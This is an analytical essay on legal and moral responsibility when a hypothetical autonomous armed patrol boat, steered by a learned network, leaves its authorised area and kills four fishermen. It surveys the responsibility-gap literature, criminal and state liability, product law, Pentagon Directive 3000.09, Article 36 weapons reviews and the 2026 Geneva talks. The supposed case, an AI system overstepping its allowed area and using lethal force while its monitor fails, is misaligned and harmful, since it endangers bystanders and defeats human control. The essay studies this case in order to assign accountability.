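A monitor and a recorder make a departure less likely and easier to investigate, but they can't rule one out. Suppose the patrol boat that plans its own patrols carries a machine gun and guards a harbour entrance. Its commander has allowed it to fire without approval at small craft that approach fast and without lights. She thought this was safe because the port had closed the entrance to all other traffic. At 2.10 in the morning the boat leaves its authorised area. Eight minutes later, in the next bay, it fires on a fishing vessel whose lights have failed and kills four people. A learned network was steering, and the recording doesn't show why the boat turned or why its monitor failed to act. The boat's makers say that nobody programmed it to leave and that they don't yet know why it did.

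The boat's shooting is easier to explain than its departure from the closed area. It fired at a vessel that matched its orders, but those orders made sense only inside that area. Responsibility for the deaths therefore depends mostly on responsibility for the departure.

### From the operator to the state

An operator on shore was watching this boat and four others. Investigators would have to show that he had a warning, enough time and a working way to stop the boat before they could blame him. If the radio link was down for seven of the eight minutes, he had one minute to notice the problem and act. If he saw the boat cross the line and did nothing, he is at fault regardless of what the network was doing.

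The commander sent the boat and gave it permission to fire. She is at fault if she knew about earlier unexplained turns, or if she could have locked the gun outside the closed area and didn't. She may object that she is not an engineer. Edwards, a British air force officer, answered this objection in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems* (2013) by pointing out that commanders often depend on specialists. Few army or naval commanders know how an air-launched weapon's guidance works, but they take advice from their air staff and generally answer for the result. He added that commanders deciding whether to use robots did not yet have such advisers.

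Edwards thinks programmers could plausibly be held responsible for malfunctioning software or poorly tested algorithms. But most of them work in teams for a company, so he suggests vicarious liability, under which an employer is responsible for its employees' work. The company may also be at fault itself, for example if it hid a bad test result from the navy. If it disclosed the risk of unexplained turns, the philosopher Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), would hold that responsibility passes to whoever sends the boat out anyway.

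The state bought the boat, wrote the rules for its use and accepted the company's claims about it. Edwards doubts that a state could avoid all responsibility for checking those claims.

An inquiry would often find that at least one of these people or bodies had been careless, and the robot would then raise no special problem. Responsibility is harder to assign if the inquiry clears them all. The operator may have had no time, while the commander followed sound advice, the engineers ran the accepted tests, the company disclosed every risk it knew of, and the ministry checked the results.

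### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow developed it for weapons. Their reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine learns or chooses its own actions, nobody has enough control or foresight.
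3. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it.
4. So when the machine kills wrongly, nobody can fairly be held responsible.
5. A war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such machines.

The fifth step is Sparrow's alone. Matthias thinks people can't do without learning machines, and concludes that morality and law will have to change.

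Matthias supports the second step by describing how control normally passes from a maker to a user. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and a user who follows it takes over control and therefore responsibility. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it works.

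His main example is a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator didn't command it to. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

If the patrol boat's network stopped learning before delivery, its engineers had more control than the programmer of the Mars vehicle. They chose all the training examples and could test the finished network as often as they liked. Matthias's point still partly applies, because they couldn't tell why the network produced a given action or test it in every situation.

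Sparrow's example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error and had its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. He argues that we can't fairly blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. Holding the programmers responsible would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice. The machine can't be punished, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and damage to a circuit board is not the kind of suffering that matters.

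Sparrow compares self-directing military robots to child soldiers. A child in combat makes real choices, so the adults don't fully control what happens, yet the child doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. An army can insist that the commanding officer take the blame for a robot, but he thinks this would be unjust to the officer.

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy consists only in being somewhat unpredictable, using it may be like firing long-range artillery. The officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target and is responsible if it does. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose in some stronger sense, and he admits that the nature of this choice remains "somewhat mysterious". Champagne and Tonkens (2013) stress in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that this excludes every military robot that existed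 when they wrote. The patrol boat's network turns sensor readings into steering commands, and nothing in the case suggests that it has values or aims of its own. By Sparrow's reasoning, then, the commander is probably responsible for the four deaths.

### Four replies

The most direct reply is to dispute the second step. Everyone involved knew that the boat might do something unforeseen, even though nobody foresaw that it would turn at 2.10. The commander couldn't control which vessel it would fire on, but she controlled whether an armed boat went out. If the risk of a departure is 1 in 10,000 per mission and a navy runs 100 missions a day, it should expect a departure about every 100 days, so it can't call the first one unforeseeable.

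Matthias anticipates part of this with the example of a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He grants that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but denies that statistics settle who is responsible for a particular error. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, a lift can still leave someone waiting for half an hour.

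This is true, but people are often blamed for taking a risk without knowing whom it would harm. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit. The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody had enough foresight to be blamed for anything. It does not show that somebody is always to blame, because the risk may have been reasonable. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons whose accidents are typically blameless. Whether that would be true of patrol boats depends on how carefully navies choose and test them.

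Champagne and Tonkens dispute the first step instead. They propose that a person of high military or political standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if that person did nothing else to cause the deaths. Accepting this burden would come with holding a prestigious office. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They claim only that someone could answer for such robots, and don't endorse using them. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard make a similar proposal, the "moral gambit", in *A Moral Bind?* (2023). Under it, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could predict or intend.

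A signature can settle some kinds of responsibility, such as who must resign, apologise or pay, but not blame. It doesn't make the minister guilty of the killings, just as a man who offers to serve a murderer's sentence doesn't become the murderer. A signature could also prevent harm, because a minister who will have to answer for the boats has good reason to ask for better evidence before signing. In practice, though, ministers might pass the form down to a captain who can't easily refuse to sign.

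The third reply is that people are still responsible even though no one person had full control. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke bases this reply on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people with different powers. Civil courts also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to the company.

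Sharing blame works when several people each did something a little wrong. Perhaps the engineers tested the robot on too few moonless nights and the commander allowed a wider field of fire than she needed. Neither error alone would have killed anyone. But if the inquiry finds that everyone acted reasonably, there is no fault to divide. Sharing blame can also make it harder to assign in practice, because each person can blame the others.

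Finally, some people argue that the gap in responsibility is no wider with robots than with human subordinates. A commander doesn't control a captain's choices from moment to moment either, yet she is responsible for giving him the task, training him and supervising him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a commander's responsibility ends where a subordinate's choice begins, and it means she has no less responsibility for a robot than for a captain. But if a captain takes his crew into the next bay and shoots fishermen, a court can try him as well as his superior. If the robot boat does the same, there is no captain to try, and the commander's responsibility doesn't replace his share.

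*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this missing share of responsibility is an illusion, and that Sparrow's picture is incoherent because it describes a machine that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. On this view, the boat is responsible if it decides in the full sense, and otherwise people made the decisions that matter. The second description fits the patrol boat well. Sparrow could answer that the child soldier shows a middle position is possible, which may be a good answer for machines much more capable than this boat.

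The third step has critics too. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that if a robot committed a crime, there would be no appropriate target for punishment. Courts fine companies, which can't suffer, but Champagne and Tonkens point out that a fine works because it hurts people, such as shareholders who lose money. Scrapping the patrol boat would also hurt its owners without punishing the boat.

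Even if someone accepts the blame, the relatives of the four dead may still lack an explanation. Santoni de Sio (2021) separates four responsibility gaps: culpability, giving an account to the people affected, giving an account to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. A minister who agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever the robot does can fill the first gap at most. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know both who was responsible and what the reasons were. If nobody can reconstruct what the network responded to, they may never learn the reasons.

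### War crimes and the guilty mind

A court can't convict someone just because philosophers agree that he is responsible. No court appears to have decided a case in which a self-directing weapon left its authorised area and killed someone, so lawyers have to reason from general rules.

Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. The treaty of the International Criminal Court usually requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2014 the court's appeals judges, ruling on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, interpreted such knowledge as virtual certainty that the result would follow. In 2003 trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied a less strict standard, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking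 civilians.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, notes that a machine's actions lack *mens rea* (a guilty mind), which could make criminal law useless as an incentive to use such weapons responsibly. It suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for guilt, but acknowledges that blaming that person for an unpredictable action can seem unfair.

If the boat had a 1 per cent chance of leaving its area on each mission, its commander was far from virtually certain that it would leave when she sent it out. Over 500 such missions, at least one departure is almost certain, though most departures would kill nobody. It is unsettled whether near certainty about a whole campaign could count as knowledge about a single mission.

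"It was not programmed to do that" is a good defence for an engineer accused of intending the attack, if it means that nobody wrote an instruction to leave the area or shoot fishermen. The defence is weak against a charge of recklessness, because people who build a machine to choose its own actions know that some choices will surprise them. It also doesn't help a commander who sent out a boat knowing that it fired on fishing vessels.

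Prosecutors have to prove what the accused person knew, and the network's calculations are relevant only as evidence of that. Not yet knowing why the robot acted as it did therefore matters less than it may seem, but it can still create a reasonable doubt. If false satellite signals might have caused the departure, and nobody could have expected them that night, the defence can say so and the prosecution may be unable to rule it out.

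Command responsibility is a separate rule for leaders who fail to control their forces. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, that she knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In the patrol boat case, the first requirement isn't met unless the operator or someone else under her command committed a crime, because the boat is not a person and can't commit one. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of existing doctrines that might be used instead.

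If lawmakers extended command responsibility to machines, "It was not programmed to do that" would be largely irrelevant, because commanders don't program their soldiers either. "We do not yet know why" might excuse the boat's first departure from its area, since the commander had no notice of the fault. But it would make a second departure much harder to excuse, because she would already know that the boat could leave its area and would have no grounds for thinking that it wouldn't do so again.

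National military law includes less serious offences that fit the case better. American officers, for example, can face charges of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, neither of which requires intent to kill. A court could convict the commander of failing to read a test report, and it would not need to decide what the network was doing.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of anything. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The rules include no general requirement of fault. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their orders.

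The patrol boat's conduct is therefore easy to attribute to the state whose navy sent it, whatever the company says about its programming. Proving that the state broke the laws of war is harder. Those laws forbid attacks directed at civilians and require attackers to take feasible precautions, but they don't forbid every mistake that kills civilians. The lack of an explanation helps the state, because the relatives would have to show which precaution it failed to take, and the navy holds the recording. If the next bay belonged to a neutral country, that country would have a simpler complaint, because an armed boat had entered its waters and opened fire without its consent.

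States sometimes pay compensation without a court ruling. Edwards cites a report that the United States paid reparations to Bulgaria after an American missile aimed at a target in Yugoslavia in 1999 went astray and hit a house in Sofia. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to the official explanation, as Edwards describes it, the crew mistook the airliner for an attack they had often practised against and ignored readings that contradicted this. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

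The relatives of the four fishermen could do little to force such a payment. Foreign courts generally refuse to hear claims against a state for what its forces did in war, and many states' own courts do the same.

### Suing the maker

Product liability looks more promising, because in many countries a victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. A boat that leaves its area and shoots at fishermen seems defective in the ordinary sense of the word.

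A company could then hurt its own case by saying "It was not programmed to do that." If it means that the boat did something outside its design, it has nearly admitted a defect. It would do better to argue that the boat worked as designed and that the navy had accepted the risk. Saying "We do not yet know why" usually helps a company, because the relatives have to connect a defect to the deaths. But some courts allow a jury to infer a defect from an accident that would not normally happen without one.

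The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if a victim shows both that one is likely and that technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a civilian boat who can't explain a departure might therefore be worse off than one who can. It is untested whether relatives of people killed in a war could use the directive against an arms maker.

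In the United States, the relatives would meet the government-contractor defence. In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if it can show three things:

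- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The court reasoned that lawsuits would otherwise let juries second-guess the government's choices about military equipment, and that suppliers would pass the cost back to the government.

The defence fits a hatch better than a learned network. An official can approve the way a hatch opens by looking at a drawing, but nobody at the ministry could have approved the turn at 2.10 by examining millions of weights. If the navy asked only for a boat that stays inside its area, the relatives could argue that the specification was too vague, because it didn't say how the network should do so, and that a boat that left its area did not conform to it. "It was not programmed to do that" would support both arguments.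 A company would have a stronger defence if the navy had approved the type of network, the training data and an acceptable rate of departures from the area.

"We do not yet know why" is relevant to the third condition, which requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about. That gives the supplier some reason not to look for others. But it can know of a danger without knowing the cause. If the boat had made two unexpected turns during trials, the company would have to report them even if its engineers could not explain them.

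A second obstacle could end the case before any of this came up. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and several companies that helped build Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims because the deaths resulted from combat. The *Vincennes* had a human crew who decided to fire, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a boat that fired by itself. But the harm the boat did would also have occurred in combat, so the same reasoning could apply. If other courts followed it, neither of the company's statements would affect the outcome.

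### Paying without finding fault

Because of these obstacles, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should instead be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even when nobody intended the violations. She later extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including accidents that break no law. She regards the lack of compensation for such accidents as an old problem that autonomous weapons have made more visible.

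A 1972 treaty on space objects provides a precedent outside war. A state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody proves the state was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

Under Crootof's broader proposal, the relatives would have to show only that the boat belonged to the state and killed the fishermen. They would receive the same compensation even if the boat was not programmed to do that or nobody yet knew why it did. The state would also have a financial reason to demand better recorders and monitors from its suppliers, since it would pay for every departure it failed to prevent. Matthias notes that societies already deal with blameless accidents similarly, by spreading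 the cost through taxes and insurance.

Payment has limits as a form of responsibility. A rich state might treat it as a running cost and carry on as before. Nobody is condemned when a state pays, so payment can't satisfy people who think a wrongful killing calls for punishment. States would also have to agree to the scheme and to a body to assess claims, and the states with the most robots have the least to gain. The proposal is still the best answer when an inquiry clears everybody, because there is nobody to punish and the families still need money.

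### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who could have done little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she warns that the human operator of a complex system may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it.

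The closest court case is civilian. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The investigators also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

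Vasquez did neglect her job, so she isn't entirely an innocent scapegoat. But her employer had asked her to watch a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake, which is a task people do badly. The operator of the patrol boat has the same task with five machines. His name appears in that night's log, while the decisions that gave him one minute to react are spread over years of design and purchasing meetings.

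An army can also put a person nominally in charge of a weapon such as the Phalanx gun, which monitors and reacts far better than a person can, according to *Warfare*. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues against thinking of military AI as a single weapon that replaces a soldier, since many states combine people and machines in teams. It calls for rethinking the legal framework, partly so that the wrong people are not held responsible.

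Commanders may also use automated systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, fears that they will do this under pressure to act faster than their adversaries, and considers it a more pressing danger than machines acquiring moral standing of their own. The patrol boat's commander might say that the network chose the route and the operator was on watch. Both statements would be true, but she was the one who allowed the boat to fire without approval.

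An inquiry can guard against both mistakes by starting with the people who had the most time to think and asking the same questions about everyone: what did they know about the risk, what could they have changed, and what would they have had to give up to change it? The operator had a minute to act and only one button to press. The commander had an afternoon to decide whether to lock the gun outside the closed area, and the company and the ministry had several years to decide whether the boat should have such a lock.

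## What do military rules and treaty talks require?

A lock that stopped the patrol boat's gun from firing outside the closed harbour entrance would probably have saved the four fishermen. If the boat belonged to the US Navy, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, would come close to requiring one. No treaty does, and in November 2026 governments agreed to spend two more years working on international rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

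### The American area rule covers shooting

Under the directive, testing and training must give the Department of Defense "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time frame and geographic area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

When the boat aimed at the fishing vessel in the next bay, it should therefore have held its fire or asked the operator. If the radio link was down, it had to hold its fire. A lock that enables or disables the gun based on the boat's position would be a simple way to comply.

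The rule doesn't cover movement, so the boat did not break it by leaving the harbour, and could have kept cruising with a loaded gun and still complied. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots at all.

Other parts of the directive come closer to covering movement. Weapons must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", and a boat that strays into the next bay fails that requirement. Designers must also minimise failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. Under that definition, straying matters only to the extent that it makes an unintended engagement more likely.

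It is also unclear whether the geographic area limits the robot's position or the target's. A robot boat just inside the area could fire at a vessel a kilometre outside it, and lawyers could disagree about whether the engagement took place inside the area. Because the rule refers to the commander's intentions, she can settle this by specifying both limits in her order.

### Switching off, retesting and explaining

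The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, require the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requirement isn't limited to shooting, so it covers an armed boat's departure. It doesn't specify who must be able to switch the boat off, or how quickly. An off switch on the operator's screen would satisfy the wording, but it wouldn't work if the boat lost its link to the operator. Only a run-time monitor on board could act then.

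Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They can search for it, for example by simulating large numbers of random situations, even though they can't write a test for behaviour nobody has thought of.

When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states". This requirement suits explicitly programmed software. If an engineer adds a "follow contact" mode to a boat that already has "patrol" and "return home", testers know what to examine. But retraining a neural network may change how the boat steers in every mode without adding a new one, so the list of modes doesn't show testers where to look.

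Before the forces receive an autonomous weapon, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They could correct a mistyped coordinate in minutes. If they don't know why a network turned the boat, they can retrain it quickly but can't be confident that they have removed the cause.

The directive requires only a general kind of explanation. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the danger. Relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its makers developed it. An engineer could meet both requirements by describing the network's training data and procedure, even if she had no idea why the boat turned at 2.10. The directive doesn't specify what a recorder must store, although the department's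 director of testing must set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. It also sets no deadline for explaining an incident, so a maker could reply that the reasons would become clear in time without breaking any of these rules.

### Who has to approve the weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

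Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed robots against sudden attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage only "materiel", meaning equipment. The navy might claim this exemption for the harbour boat. Its claim would depend on whether a small craft with people on board counts as materiel, and whether an operator watching five boats counts as supervising them.

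A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether a retrained network needs one.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of such waivers in its 2026 defence act, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

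### The missing revision

In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated by 3 September. No new edition appears to have become public by early December, and Vincent doesn't mention one in a 2 December report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The department may have issued an update quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

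The memorandum, which gives some idea of what a new edition would contain, requires the department to assure that its AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor and correct what a system does, which would cover a departure. None of the four qualities requires anyone to explain the system's actions, so a new edition could drop "explainable" and still be consistent with the memorandum.

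Under another clause, the government must ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off its robots in the middle of a war. But after a departure by one boat, a maker that discovered a dangerous fault overnight would also need the government's approval before it could stop the other boats.

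Officials argue that the old process is too slow. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators on 19 May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. As an example, he described a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the budget of the group developing the Pentagon's drones was due to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support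 it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Michael's interceptor shows why a person may have no time to approve a shot during an attack. Officials review the weapon long before that, so the 90-second limit is not a reason to speed up their review. Electronic warfare is a better argument for a faster review. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a robot with thoroughly reviewed but outdated software may be more likely to go astray than one with a hurried update.

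A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows what a faster process might look like, though it covers only counter-drone weapons and equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

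Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to a rushed revision in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He fears weaker safeguards would lead to the deaths of American troops and of civilians in countries that host them. After such an incident, a host country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an adversary has a reason to cause one by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons crossing their territory. False satellite signals could cause the kind of incident he describes by sending an armed robot over an ally's border.

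In his letter, he writes that the existing directive ensures that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". That is accurate for engagements, but readers could take it to mean that the directive already keeps the robots themselves inside an area.

Congress could put some limits into law, and the secretary could not change them by issuing a new directive. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a law would restrict when the patrol boat could fire but probably not where it could go.

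### Why learning strains a legal review

More than 170 states also have a treaty duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When they study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before a weapon enters service.

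Reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether a treaty bans it, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, reviewers can test its accuracy and leave the choice of target to the soldier. The harbour boat's software chooses the target, so reviewers have to examine that choice as well.

Reviewers might let the boat fire on fast, unlit craft in a closed harbour entrance but not in a bay full of fishermen, so they could approve it on condition that the navy uses it only in closed waters. That condition protects fishermen only if the boat stays there. How often the boat leaves those waters therefore helps determine whether the navy can use it lawfully, though engineers may regard this as a navigation problem.

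A review describes the weapon as it was during testing. If the boat keeps adjusting its network at sea, by the thirtieth night its software differs from what the reviewers approved, and nobody has checked whether using the changed boat would be lawful.

Even if the boat is stopped from learning at sea, engineers may update its software faster than reviewers can approve it. Suppose they retrain the network monthly and a review takes three months. By the time reviewers approve one version, three newer ones exist. The navy can use the old software, send out a version nobody has reviewed, or decide that the changes are too small to need a review. A 10-day review would keep up with monthly updates, as long as testers had already collected the evidence.

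Reviewers could reduce the work by relying on a monitor and gun lock that retraining doesn't change. They would still have to study how each new network behaves inside the area.

Article 36 has other weaknesses. It doesn't prescribe a review method, no international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them, so two navies could review the same boat and reach opposite conclusions without either finding out.

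### British, NATO and French policies

Britain's main statement on explaining military AI is in a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires people responsible for an AI system to appropriately understand the system and its outputs, and designers to build in ways to provide this understanding. Where a learned system is hard to explain fully, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable for it. A good record of where the boat went and what it fired at might therefore be enough, even if nobody could interpret the network. This is more realistic than demanding a full explanation, but it lets the official who wants to use the boat decide how much explanation is enough.

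NATO adopted principles for AI in 2021 that include explainability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are commitments by governments, and a civilian injured by a military robot can't enforce them.

France's Defence Ethics Committee addressed learning more directly in the same year. It advised the armed forces to renounce lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. This would rule out a boat that rewrote its own targeting rules at sea and acted on them without that assessment, but not one that engineers retrained in port.

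### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

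Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. Most countries at the conference supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

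The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua cited a Guardian report that Russia had drawn out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

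Moving from a list of elements to an instrument is progress, but the states that prevented a binding mandate this time can do so again in 2028. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. They might have enough support, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

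### Banning unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Its 2021 position described an unpredictable weapon as one whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and their use near civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

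It is unclear whether this would ban the patrol boat. The Red Cross refers to a weapon's effects, which people can sometimes predict without understanding the software. If the boat had completed 30,000 realistic missions without a departure and had a verified gun lock, the navy could argue that its effects were predictable enough. A stricter reader could reply that the makers must also explain those effects, and can't if they don't know why the boat turns. That reading would prohibit most weapons steered by learned networks. The word "sufficiently" allows both readings, and negotiators would have to decide what evidence is enough.

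The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is adequate. It already protects civilians and prohibits weapons that troops can't direct at a military target. Supporters of this view add that definitions become outdated quickly and that a broad ban could prohibit weapons that harm fewer civilians than human gunners do. India has also called a binding treaty premature.

The absence of a treaty that mentions robots would not make it lawful for a navy to send a self-directing boat into a crowded bay. But existing law leaves each state to judge how much unpredictability is acceptable, usually in a review nobody else sees. Someone who trusts those reviews has little need for a new treaty, but the Red Cross proposal would give states that distrust another state's review a common standard to cite.

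The table applies each position to the patrol boat.

| Rules | It leaves the area and returns without firing | It fires on the fishing vessel | The maker can't explain why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The area rule doesn't apply, but the department must be able to switch the boat off | The boat should have stopped or asked an operator | No duty to explain a single incident |
| Article 36 review | The condition that the boat stays in closed waters looks unreliable | The state has strong reason to review the boat again | Reviewers may refuse approval |
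| Existing law, with no new treaty | Usually no violation, unless the boat enters another state's waters | Unlawful if the attackers neglected feasible precautions | The state must still investigate a suspected war crime |
| Red Cross proposal | The boat has exceeded a required limit on its area, and may be too unpredictable to use | As under existing law, with stronger grounds for a ban | A ban is possible, depending on what counts as sufficient explanation |

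If the boat were unarmed, most of these rules would not apply. Its commander's order, ordinary maritime rules and the rights of any country whose waters it entered would still limit where it could go.
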